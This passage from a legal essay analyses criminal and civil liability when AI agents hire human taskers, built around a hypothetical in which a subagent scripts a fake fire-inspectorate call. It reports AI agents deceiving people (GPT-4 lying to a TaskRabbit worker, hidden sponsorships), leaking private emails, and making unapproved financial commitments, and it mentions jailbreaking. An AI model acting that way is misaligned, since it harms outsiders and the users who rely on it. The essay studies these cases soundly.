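A tasker is usually an adult who chooses to accept the job, and criminal courts are reluctant to say that one person caused another's free choice. The House of Lords considered this issue in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). *Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, quotes the agreed facts. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who lived in the same hostel and wanted "a bit to make him sleep". *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008) recounts that Bosque injected himself and gave back the empty syringe. After Kennedy left, Bosque appeared to stop breathing, and he was dead by the time he reached hospital.

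The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. It held that someone who supplies a drug is never guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult freely takes it and dies. A user whose AI agent hired a tasker might try the same argument, since nobody forced the tasker to take the job.

The argument fails if the tasker did not know the relevant facts. Bosque knew that the syringe contained heroin, whereas the warehouse tasker knew there was a script but not that it was false. The tasker's choice was free but uninformed, and the rule in *Kennedy* requires both freedom and knowledge.

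The American legal scholar Sanford Kadish gave the best-known explanation of this line in *Complicity, Cause, and Blame* (1985). He argued that people can cause physical events but cannot, in the same sense, cause the fully voluntary acts of others, which they can only help or encourage. The law therefore needs a separate category, complicity, for people who help others commit crimes. As Capps explains, this account rests on the "Doctrine of Intervening Causes", a general limit in the common law on what one person can cause through another. In Alldridge's summary, Kadish thinks a person's act breaks the causal chain only if that person acts voluntarily, autonomously and knowing all the relevant facts.

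On Kadish's account, a user who wanted the crime is the perpetrator if the tasker is ignorant, because the user has then caused the act. If the tasker knows everything, the user is an accomplice who has encouraged someone else's crime. The difference may hardly matter in practice, because under 18 USC 2(a), anyone who aids, commands or induces a federal offence is punishable as a principal. English law has a similar rule.

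Kennedy escaped conviction for manslaughter altogether because injecting oneself is not a crime, so Bosque committed no crime that Kennedy could have assisted. A tasker who knowingly made a criminal phone call would commit a crime, and the user could be liable for assisting it.

Moore, in *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, rejects the argument that a free act breaks causation, listing it among the "bad reasons" for treating accomplices as not causing the harm. If Moore is right, the objection fails even when the tasker knows everything.

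Many taskers will have suspicions but not full knowledge, and on Kadish's account suspicion does not break the chain of causation. Whether the suspicion is strong enough to make the tasker guilty is a separate question. If it is, the user can be an accomplice instead.

A harder case arises when the performer is guilty of something less serious than the instigator intended. In *R v Richards* (1973), a woman hired two men to beat her husband. They hurt him less than she had wanted, and the court convicted them of a lesser wounding offence than hers. The Court of Appeal then reduced her conviction to match theirs. Alldridge reports that one critic proposed treating the men as "semi-innocent" agents. The critic saw no reason why a performer's partial guilt should help the instigator if a person can act through someone wholly innocent. Alldridge rejected the proposal because it would convict the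 woman of procuring an aggravated wounding that, in his view, she had not procured.

In *Howe*, the House of Lords disapproved of *Richards*, so in England a performer's lesser guilt no longer limits the instigator's. A tasker who half suspects the truth still complicates the charge and the evidence, but does not let a guilty user easily escape liability.

### Crimes that require the offender in person

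The doctrine works best for crimes defined by a result, such as murder, because almost any way of causing the result counts. It works less well for crimes defined by conduct. Alldridge points out that a charge of rape against Leak as perpetrator would have had to allege that he had sex with his wife without her consent, which was not what had happened. That would not have been a crime at the time either, because English law did not recognise rape within marriage during cohabitation, a rule the courts abandoned in 1991. Alldridge thinks convicting people of acts they did not commit, because they did something equally bad, violates the principle that criminal liability must rest on a stated offence.

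His examples include a burglar who sends a child, a trained monkey or a robot into a building. Burglary in England requires entry, and it is doubtful whether the person outside has entered. In *Pratt v Martin* (1911), judges held that a man who sent his dog onto someone else's land had not entered the land himself. An AI agent that gets into a computer system might raise fewer difficulties, since nobody enters a computer in person, but that would depend on the wording of the offence.

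A careless person who acts through someone else can sometimes escape liability. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus driver followed a conductor's negligent directions. The court acquitted the conductor of aiding and abetting careless driving, because the driver had not been careless and the conductor had not been driving.

*R v Else* (1964) is closer to the warehouse call because it involved a false claim to an official role. Else arranged a mock wedding to deceive the bride's mother. The man who conducted it, Kemp, thought he was taking part in a charade, so the court quashed his conviction for falsely pretending to be a clergyman. The court assumed that Else's conviction for aiding and abetting depended on Kemp's. The later decision in *Cogan and Leak* weakens that assumption, but a court may still find, as in *Else*, that there was no crime for the organiser to have assisted.

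Kadish, whom Alldridge quotes, thought such limits "wholly technical". He argued that if it is fair to punish someone for helping a guilty person commit an offence, it is equally fair to punish someone for causing an unwitting person to do the same thing. Legislators can remove much of the difficulty through careful drafting. In 1951 Congress amended section 2(b) to cover an act that would be an offence if performed by the defendant "or another". A defendant can therefore be guilty even if only someone else could commit the offence directly.

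Alldridge prefers to convict the instigator as an accessory to a wrongful act, even if the person who performed it has an excuse. Williams (1992) replied in *Innocent Agency and Causation* that an innocent person's act is not a crime to which anyone can be an accessory, so the instigator must be the perpetrator. Alldridge (1992) answered in *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation* that existing rules on complicity made the doctrine of innocent agency unnecessary. AI agents give Williams's position an advantage that neither man was considering. If software performs every step, no human intermediary has done anything wrongful, so Alldridge's approach is unavailable. The prosecution would have to treat the software as the user's instrument.

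### The warehouse call, with and without a guilty mind

Suppose the warehouse is in a place where knowingly posing as a public official to deceive someone is a crime. In one version of the case, a manager at the firm wants exactly the call that took place and tells the orchestrator to arrange it. The orchestrator and the other company's subagent are instruments, and the tasker, who believes the script, is an innocent agent. The manager has the guilty mind and caused the call.

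Saying that the tasker was a stranger, or that the manager was asleep when the call took place, would not help the manager. Alldridge raises a similar problem about Fagin, who sends children out to steal in *Oliver Twist*. Fagin might be asleep when a boy takes a handkerchief, so a court has to consider what Fagin intended when he sent the boy out. For the manager, the relevant time would be when the instruction went to the orchestrator.

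The manager's best defence would be that the offence requires a person to do the posing. Prosecutors would have a good answer under a provision like 18 USC 2(b), because the manager deliberately caused an act that would have been criminal if he or she had performed it. In England, prosecutors might do better to charge the manager with procuring the offence, as they did with Leak, and would have to deal with *Else*. The rival's $90,000 loss is not part of this offence. If the manager wanted only an answer, the doctrine would not make the warehouse's closure an intended crime, although the loss could affect the sentence.

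The guilty person can be someone lower in the chain. If an employee of the other company had told its subagent to impersonate officials whenever a business refused to answer, the employee could be the offender, and the firm could be as innocent as the tasker.

In the other version, which is closer to the original facts, a manager asks whether the warehouse has opened. Nobody at either company wants a false call or knows that one is likely. The subagent writes the script, but it cannot legally have mens rea. The tasker is still innocent, so nobody can be convicted under the doctrine. Mukherjee and Chang describe a similar problem, in which a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends and the agent creates several subagents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's request was general and lawful, and may be too remotely connected to the copying to make the user liable.

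Some cases will fall between these versions, such as when a manager says to get the answer by any means. Whether that shows an intention to deceive is largely a question of proof. Citing a 1985 decision, Krook suggests that a user who intends one crime may be responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that approach in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is evidence of intention but not a substitute for it. Fewer users may therefore be responsible under English law than Krook's account implies.

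After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while driving itself in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, Mukherjee and Chang report. The safety driver later faced charges. The case shows how prosecutors can turn to the nearest human when nobody higher up has committed a crime, although it did not involve innocent agency. In the second version of the warehouse case, that human is the tasker, and the doctrine at least protects a tasker who honestly believed the script.

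A court can trace the call through any number of AI agents and taskers to a person who intended it. But it cannot establish a guilty mind by combining a manager's harmless question, a developer's imperfect safeguards and a tasker's honest mistake. If nobody had a guilty mind, nobody committed this offence, and the rival would need a civil claim to recover the $90,000.

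## The view that deployers should answer for AI agents as employers answer for staff

Under respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", a civil court can order an employer to compensate people whom an employee wrongs in the course of the job, even if the employer neither intended the harm nor could have prevented it. Some lawyers would apply this rule, or something close to it, to businesses that deploy AI agents. The rival in the warehouse example would then not need to show that a manager wanted the lie.

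### What the injured person has to show

The first requirement is an employment relation. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a legal agent as an employee if the principal directs, or has the right to direct, how the work is done. Courts consider factors such as who supplies the tools and whether the worker runs a separate business. English courts do not require an employment contract. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), a prisoner working in a prison kitchen accidentally dropped a sack of food on the catering manager. The UK Supreme Court held the ministry liable because its relationship with the prisoner was close enough to employment.

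The employee must also have committed a wrong, such as negligence or deceit, within the scope of employment. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down a pedestrian in the City of London, and its owner argued that his servant had no business driving there. The judge told the jury that a master is liable if a servant makes a detour to see a friend while on the master's business, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own". The jury found for the pedestrian.

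An employer can be liable for something an employee does against orders. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the driver of a horse-drawn bus pulled across the road to block a rival company's bus, which overturned. His employer had expressly told its drivers not to obstruct other buses, but it still had to pay if he was trying, however badly, to serve its business rather than settle a private score.

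### Why someone blameless should pay

The usual reasons for making employers answer for their staff are practical. An employer decides what work to assign, can supervise or dismiss the people who do it, and keeps the profits. It can also insure against accidents and spread the cost through its prices. If it has to pay for its employees' wrongs, it has a reason to prevent them, including in ways that a court would find hard to assess afterwards.

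Much of this applies to deployers. A deployer saves wages by using an AI agent, and can limit what the agent may spend or whom it may contact. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a deployer that can configure, constrain and stop an AI agent probably has enough control to count as an employer. The argument that employers can spread losses is weaker for someone who runs an AI agent at home and has no customers or business insurance.

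Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts the arguments from benefit and incentives but does not endorse the employer's rule for deployers. Deployers choose AI agents because they expect an advantage, whereas an outsider may not know that an AI agent is involved and so cannot take precautions. Leaving the loss with the outsider would therefore give nobody a useful incentive. But Herbosch considers liability without fault too inflexible for deployers and would judge them by how carefully they relied on the AI agent, given what its developer had told them. Holding deployers liable for every harm could also discourage uses of AI agents that benefit people who never pay for them, such as future patients.

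Herbosch's approach is fairer to a careful deployer, but it makes the harmed person's case harder to prove. Showing that a deployer was careless may require its settings and logs, which an outsider does not have. Under respondeat superior, the harmed person must prove what the employee did wrong, but not that the employer failed to supervise them properly.

### How the law treats automated systems now

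The *Restatement*'s commentary describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them and says that they cannot be legal agents. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus on this. An AI agent therefore cannot literally be an employee.

Treating an AI agent as an instrument does not make its deployer liable for everything it does. A driver whose brakes fail without warning is not usually liable for the crash, because the driver was not careless. But if a company's employee were driving and had been careless, the company would have to pay even if it was not at fault. Treating AI agents as employees would therefore make deployers liable in more cases than treating the agents as instruments does.

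The difference can affect how much a defendant pays. In the United States, juries often divide fault into percentages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, explains that a court adds an employee's share of the fault to the employer's. If the same rule applied to AI systems, then on the study's figures a deployer with 40% of the fault would also answer for its AI system's 15%, for a total of 55%. In a real Pennsylvania case, the jury put 45% of the fault on an employer and 19% on its employee. The total of 64% passed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability, which allows the injured person to collect the full award from one defendant.

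In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer. The decision is sometimes mistaken for a ruling that a company is liable for its chatbot as it would be for an employee. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

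The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and found that the airline itself had committed negligent misrepresentation by not taking reasonable care to make the information accurate. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) therefore uses the case as an example of an "errant tool". The decision was made in a small claim and binds no other court. The customer was also dealing directly with the airline, whereas the rival in the warehouse example had no such relationship with either company.

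In *Mobley v Workday*, filed in 2023, a job applicant sued the supplier of automated screening software rather than the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that the US law against employment discrimination covers "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed on the basis that Workday could be such an agent. She rejected a claim that Workday was an employment agency but thought it plausible that employers had delegated to it the task of rejecting and selecting candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

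The "agent" in the Mobley v. Workday ruling is Workday, a company, not its software. If Mobley wins, Workday will be liable for its own part in the decisions, so this is not respondeat superior. The ruling still helps supporters of the employment analogy, because Judge Lin found nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating work to an automated system from delegating it to a person.

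No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval to a collective claim of age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss amended claims (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). On 10 November Workday asked her to break up the age collective and refuse to allow wider class actions. Workday calls itself a software vendor "that made none of the decisions" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

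Two US states have limited the use of AI as a legal defence. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim simply by saying that the system acted autonomously. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. Claimants must still establish a basis for liability, so neither law makes a deployer liable for everything its AI agent does.

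### An employee with several masters

Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that the employment analogy fails because it is unclear who the employer is. One company trains the model, another may run it, a third may build the AI agent around it, and a user then gives the agent a goal. All of them influence what the agent does, and their interests can conflict. The paper cites a study of 23 AI models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

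A human buyer who did that would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires a legal agent to put the principal's interests first. Legal agents also owe duties of disclosure, care and obedience, and the paper argues that AI agents cannot reliably meet any of them. In another study it cites, AI agents released 124 emails containing private data after someone other than their owner said a request was urgent. The threat of a lawsuit cannot deter an AI agent, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

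These failures are good evidence that users should not trust an AI agent as they would a lawyer, but much weaker evidence against making deployers pay. A legal agent owes loyalty and obedience to the principal, whereas respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, protects outsiders. An employer must compensate a stranger for a wrong committed within the scope of the job, even if the employee was disloyal and careless. The rule can also work without deterring the AI agent, provided it makes the deployer more careful.

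Courts have also dealt with employees who answered to two companies. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a worker supplied by one company and supervised by another damaged a sprinkler and flooded a factory. England's Court of Appeal held both companies liable and divided the cost equally. Cheong and colleagues themselves note that American law lets a legal agent serve several principals if all of them give informed consent. If an AI agent serves several companies, it may therefore be right for them to share the damages, though finding out which of them had enough control would be harder than it is for a factory worker.

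A more serious difficulty is that an employer may lack the control that respondeat superior requires if it could not foresee what an AI agent would do. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that screens job applicants in a way that reflects neither company policy nor any employee's wishes. Chang replies that the doctrine requires only a right to control the work, whether or not the employer uses it. The *Restatement* says that every employer retains such a right, "however infrequently exercised", and that a legal agent may exercise professional judgment that the principal has no right to direct. An employer that uses Workday can still switch off features, override decisions or end the contract.

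That reply works better for some deployers than for others. Being able to cancel a plumber's contract does not make the plumber an employee. Chang acknowledges that some courts require considerably more control over an employee than over other legal agents. A company that writes its AI agent's standing instructions, chooses its tools and can read its logs has something like an employer's control. A customer who rents a finished service and types in a goal has much less control.

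### When an AI agent departs from its task

Agency law has long dealt with incomplete instructions, a constant problem with AI agents too. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe an assistant whose boss wants an urgent document delivered 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss does not name a courier, so the assistant may reasonably choose one that costs $150 over ones costing $100 or $75. The assistant has implied authority to do what a reasonable person in that position would think the boss wanted.

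Desai and Riedl nevertheless say that applying agency law directly to AI agents is "not the best way" to understand or manage them, because software cannot consent to a relationship or fear a penalty. They prefer to use the law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, partly by restricting what an AI agent can do through other companies' systems. This could prevent some harm, but it gives courts no guidance on who should pay when the restrictions fail.

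Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, applies the distinction between a detour and a frolic to an AI agent's logs. A court would check whether a person had set a goal and whether recorded steps connected that goal to the harmful act. If the AI agent had replaced the goal with one of its own, it would be on a "computational frolic". The user would not be liable, and the claim would instead be against the developer under the rules on defective products. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm without any request from the user.

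In this scheme, an AI agent that pursues the user's goal in an unauthorised way is not on a frolic. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the result and left the method to the agent. Responsibility might then fall on a developer or deployer that let the agent make such a commitment without asking him first.

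Yao's use of logs is helpful because a court can read them without deciding what an AI agent "wanted". But Yao looks mainly at the control a user exercised, while the *Restatement* also counts control an employer could have exercised. People nearly always give AI agents goals and leave the method open, so hardly any user would resemble an employer on Yao's test, even though human employees often receive goals too.

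The frolic rule may also excuse people in the wrong cases. A human frolic usually has nothing to do with the employer's business, whereas drifting from the task is a known hazard of using AI agents. Cheong and colleagues point out that courts often decide such questions by looking at human failings that AI agents do not have, such as drunkenness or private motives. But one of the cases they cite, *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), suggests a test that does not depend on motive. A drunken sailor returning to his ship opened valves in a dry dock, flooding and damaging it. The court held the government liable because harm of that general kind was a characteristic risk of keeping a crew aboard.

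A court could similarly ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of giving that kind of work to an AI agent. Lying to get information would probably count as such a risk, since GPT-4 lied to a tasker in this way in 2023. Under this test, a deployer would be liable for much of what Yao calls a frolic.

### People and companies outside the firm

Respondeat superior does not ordinarily cover independent contractors. A tasker typically chooses which jobs to take, uses their own phone and works for many clients, so a court would probably treat them as a contractor if an outsider sued, even if they might have some rights as a worker. A script that fixes every word of a call gives the hirer more control than usual, but reading it aloud for two minutes would rarely make the tasker an employee.

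Someone who hires a contractor can still be liable for choosing carelessly, for example if a deployer lets its AI agent hire electricians without checking their licences. A hirer can also be liable when it has a duty that it cannot delegate. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a pupil suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by contractors, and the UK Supreme Court held that the council would be liable if the contractors had been negligent. Hirers are also responsible for wrongs they order. In *Ellis v Sheffield Gas Consumers* (1853), a company that paid contractors to dig up a street without permission had to compensate a woman who fell over the rubble.

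Section 3.15 of the *Restatement* covers a legal agent that appoints another person or firm to do part of its work. If the agent has authority to do this and takes responsibility for the appointee, the appointee is a legal subagent. Suppose a landlord hires a letting company, which appoints a local firm to collect rent. If the local firm loses the money, the letting company answers to the landlord. The result is different if the letting company only recruits the local firm on the landlord's behalf, because the local firm then works directly for the landlord.

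An AI agent cannot be a legal agent or subagent. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, says that a legal subagent must be personally liable to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's. AI agents have no assets to meet that liability, and their developers' instructions override those of users. The paper concludes that the company providing an AI agent must be the legal agent and take full responsibility for it. Terms of service may limit what that company owes its customers, but outsiders have not agreed to those terms.

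In a 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* blog, Srinivasan doubts that this kind of reasoning can handle a chain of agents from different companies. One company's AI agent may choose a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's, without any human choosing the combination. The deployer may not know which companies took part. Srinivasan argues that respondeat superior then fails because no identifiable principal authorised the particular acts. AB 316 prevents all three companies from blaming the AI, but does not specify which of them should pay.

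A hand-off may be authorised even if no one specifically approved it. A company that lets a purchasing manager hire suppliers is bound by the manager's choices without approving each one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly focuses on whether a hand-off to an existing AI agent was authorised. A deployer could authorise a whole class of hand-offs in advance. Each company's principal would then be the customer directly above it. But this would not make the company at the top liable for everyone below it, and the claimant would still need records showing which company did what.

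Srinivasan suggests, among other options, presuming that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer proves otherwise. That would at least give the claimant someone to sue. The presumption seems less suitable when the developer has only sold the software and another business decides what the software may spend and whom it may hire. The reasoning behind respondeat superior would instead support a presumption against the orchestrator's deployer.

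### The warehouse call as an employee's wrong

If a court treated each AI agent in the warehouse example as its deployer's employee, and the firm ran the orchestrator itself, the rival's strongest claim would probably be against the other company. That company's subagent wrote the false script to get the answer the orchestrator had requested, so it committed the misconduct while doing its job, much like the bus driver. A standing instruction never to deceive anyone would not protect the company. The tasker's status as a contractor would not protect it either, because the wrong lies in the script, which the tasker read out in good faith.

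The rival would still have to prove a wrong. Its loss was purely financial, and courts are often reluctant to compensate such losses in negligence. Deceit is the more natural claim, but it requires that someone knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. A court could ask whether a human employee with the subagent's information would have known that the fire inspectorate had nothing to do with the call, but existing law does not clearly allow this. Without that test, the employment analogy may not establish that there was a wrong for the deployer to answer for.

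The claim against the firm is weaker. Its orchestrator asked another company for information, which is not wrongful in itself, and that company would probably count as the firm's contractor. The section on legal subagents would not help the rival, because the orchestrator is not a person and so cannot appoint one. In law, the firm used software to hire the other company directly. The rival would have to show that the orchestrator chose the company carelessly, perhaps despite reports of earlier deception, or worded its request in a way that encouraged a lie. The firm probably had no duty to the rival that it could not delegate, since businesses do not normally have to protect their competitors from loss.

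Yao's questions lead to a similar result for different reasons. The logs would connect the call to the firm's lawful question, so there was no frolic, but the firm did not choose or approve the method. The firm would probably not be liable as a user, but it might be liable as the orchestrator's deployer if it had let the orchestrator commission outside work without any limits or approval.

If the firm had run both AI agents, it would answer for the script instead of the other company. A firm can therefore reduce its liability by passing doubtful work to an outside company. Firms can do the same with human contractors, but an orchestrator can pass work on in seconds without anyone at the firm deciding to. The rival's best claim is against the other company, so it may recover its $90,000 if that company is insured, but not if the company has little beyond a rented server.

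## The view that the law leaves a gap and strict liability should fill it

Strict liability holds someone responsible for harm without proof that they intended it or were careless. In civil law it determines who pays compensation. Criminal law uses it too, mostly for offences such as pollution. Its supporters want to extend it to AI agents because the other rules may not apply. The innocent-agent doctrine requires a guilty mind and respondeat superior requires a wrong by an employee, and the warehouse call may have involved neither.

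### Krook's five scenarios

Krook argues for strict liability in criminal law and describes five ways in which an AI agent might organise a crime:

- **Misaligned agent.** A user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". It sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people on the freelance site Fiverr to register the company and run meetings. The user is shocked.
- **Criminal user.** A user asks for help robbing a bank, and the AI agent hires people to rent a van and teach lock-picking.
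- **Unknown user.** The user hides behind a shell company or runs a model that needs no account, so nobody can recover the original instructions.
- **Group of users.** Several people instruct one AI agent and nobody is in charge. One of them may have gone rogue.
- **Many AI agents.** AI agents recruit other AI agents in separate branches, like the cells of a terrorist organisation, with taskers at the bottom.

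For each scenario, Krook asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the tasker would be criminally liable. The paper's table for the last scenario has no entry for the tasker, but the answer is in the text.

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Tasker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agent | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| Criminal user | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
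| Unknown user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Group of users | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Many AI agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook counts one clear case of liability among the 20 outcomes, ten that depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. The table contains one "yes", eight conditional answers, three versions of "unlikely" and eight plain noes. It matches Krook's totals only if "very unlikely" counts as a no and "unlikely" counts as conditional.

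A bigger problem is that five of the nine failures concern the AI agent, which can never be guilty under current law. Excluding the agent leaves 15 outcomes, of which only three are a plain no. One is for the unknown user, whom a court could convict if the police found the person and proved what the request was. Strict liability would not help the police find that person. The other two are for the user and the developer of the misaligned agent.

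For victims, whether all the humans escape liability at once matters more than whether every party is guilty. The table shows no scenario in which they always escape, because a tasker who knows about the crime is always liable. If the tasker is innocent, everyone escapes in the misaligned-agent scenario, probably in the unknown-user scenario, and probably in the last two if the users meant no crime. Apart from the cases with hidden users, Krook has therefore found one gap in several settings, where nobody intended a crime and the person who carried it out did so unknowingly. The warehouse call fits that description.

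Krook writes that in such cases a crime has occurred for which nobody is responsible. This is doubtful because most crimes require a guilty mind. Krook's table also has no column for deployers, even though the rival's most promising civil claim is against the company that ran the subagent.

### What Krook would change

Krook would make users and taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. For example, if AI agents became notorious for putting security flaws into software, a user whose agent did so could not plead ignorance. The paper develops this idea mainly as part of negligence, where common knowledge helps to show that a harm was foreseeable. For taskers, it discusses a possible duty to take reasonable care but hardly explains why liability should be strict. A rule based on common knowledge is also less strict than it sounds, because liability would still depend on whether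 the danger was foreseeable, though not on whether the person took reasonable precautions.

In the warehouse case, this rule would make the firm liable if most people knew that AI agents sometimes lie to get information. The tasker could be liable on the same basis, perhaps without knowing that an AI agent had set the job.

Krook also proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI model's safeguards, or "jailbreak" it. The offence requires intention, so it would not cover people who bypass safeguards by accident, but Krook accepts that it could burden people who jailbreak models for research. In the warehouse case, nobody is known to have bypassed any safeguards.

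For developers, Krook suggests strict liability offences covering systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to a society, its economy or its infrastructure. They would be modelled on the liability of chemical manufacturers whose products get into waterways. Krook would also let courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian law does, so that a developer with no proper testing might count as reckless even if no director was. But Krook would base the strict offences on a failure to install proper safeguards, which reintroduces fault. Krook also concedes that jailbreaks still work after more than 20 years of research. A developer could therefore be convicted for failing to install safeguards that nobody has managed to build. The offences would not cover the closing of one warehouse, which is not a systemic harm, though they might cover the same fault repeated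 across thousands of jobs.

### Users as keepers of dangerous animals

Krook compares releasing an AI agent to releasing a wild animal, and suggests adapting the Animals Act 1971, which applies in England and Wales. Under the Act, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species, such as a tiger, must pay for the damage it does, even if it was securely caged. For other animals, liability depends on whether the keeper knew of a characteristic, such as a particular dog's habit of biting. Krook combines these two rules and requires knowledge for both.

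Under Krook's version, the user would be the keeper. An AI agent might count as dangerous if it lacked safeguards, or if it used an open-source model that nobody had tested by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Krook worries that users would still escape liability if their AI agent had never done anything dangerous before.

The House of Lords dealt with a similar problem involving horses in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Something frightened several horses, which broke out of their field, and one collided with a car. The keepers had not been careless, and the horses were not unusually vicious. The Lords still held the keepers liable, because horses are known to bolt when they are badly frightened. A court following that reasoning would ask whether AI agents are known to lie when the truth would hinder their task, as GPT-4 did with a TaskRabbit worker in 2023, rather than whether this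 agent had lied before.

The comparison works less well for deciding who the keeper is. A farmer can inspect the fence, but a user who rents a finished service has much less control over it, so the deployer resembles the farmer more than the user does. In the warehouse case, the other company would then be the keeper of the subagent that wrote the script, and the firm would be the keeper only of the orchestrator that had asked a question.

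### The economic case

The standard economic argument for strict liability, which Steven Shavell set out in 1980, concerns how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. It does not depend on anyone deserving blame.

Suppose a deployer's AI agent does research jobs worth $250 each to the deployer. One job in 100 costs an outsider $90,000, an average of $900 a job. Having an employee approve every outside call costs $200 a job and cuts the risk to one in 1,000, or $90 a job. The check prevents an average of $810 of harm a job, so it is worth making.

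A deployer that can pay its debts would make the check under either rule, provided that courts would treat skipping it as careless. Under negligence, a deployer that makes the check pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. It earns $50 a job after the cost of the check, so it keeps taking jobs even though each one does $90 of harm on average. Under strict liability, it would have to pay that $90, which would leave it losing $40 a job, so it would stop taking them.

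The argument fails if the defendant is too poor to pay the full damages. A deployer with $9,000 cannot lose more than that. Under strict liability it would expect to pay $90 a job without the check and $9 with it, so it has no reason to spend $200 on the check. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for drivers, if insurers charged more to deployers that skipped the check.

In the example, society's loss may also be smaller than the rival's $90,000, because some customers may have bought from another warehouse, whose gain would offset part of that loss. Making deployers pay the full amount could then discourage jobs that are worth doing. This is one reason courts are wary of claims for purely financial loss.

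### Objections to liability without fault

On this reasoning, the tasker is the worst person to hold strictly liable. A tasker would need to do 3,600 jobs at $25 each to pay the rival, and could not make the call safer by reading the script more carefully. The only sure protection would be to refuse such work or charge for a risk that nobody has explained. Strict liability would also give the police a way to hold the tasker responsible, which Krook notes they have a strong incentive to find when the user is unknown and the tasker may be the only human they can identify.

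Criminal punishment raises a further objection, since a conviction condemns someone as well as costing them money. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords quashed a teacher's conviction for her part in managing a farmhouse where her tenants smoked cannabis without her knowledge. The judges presumed that Parliament does not mean to criminalise blameless people unless it makes that clear. The House was less protective of a business in *Alphacell v Woodward* (1972), where it upheld a paper manufacturer's conviction for polluting a river although nobody had proved carelessness. A developer or large deployer is more like the paper manufacturer, and a tasker more like the teacher. Civil strict liability avoids most of this objection, because an order to pay compensation does not condemn anyone as a criminal.

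A third objection is that strict liability would deter useful work. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a German court's ruling that Google is liable for the AI summaries in its search results, about 10% of which had contained mistakes in tests. Schneier thinks it would be good if liability forced Google to make such errors extremely rare. He also argues that letting companies blame a faulty AI would reward them for replacing human writers, lawyers and doctors, since the AI would be cheaper and would also remove their liability.

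That is a good argument for treating AI agents no more leniently than staff, but it does not show that the law should treat them more harshly. If a company had to pay for every harm done by an AI agent but only for careless acts by a human contractor, it might hire the human even when the AI agent was safer.

### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316, which stops defendants from simply blaming an AI system's autonomy, is more limited than strict liability, though the two are often discussed together. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office linked the law to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

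Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which AB 316 added, defendants keep their other defences and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and other people's share of the fault. In the warehouse case, neither company could defend itself simply by arguing that the subagent had acted on its own. Either could argue that nobody would have expected a question about opening dates to lead to a bogus call from the fire inspectorate. The two arguments rely on nearly the same facts, so judges will have to decide how much of the barred defence defendants can still use when they argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The rival would still have to prove a wrong such as negligence or deceit.

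### The European Union's new product rules

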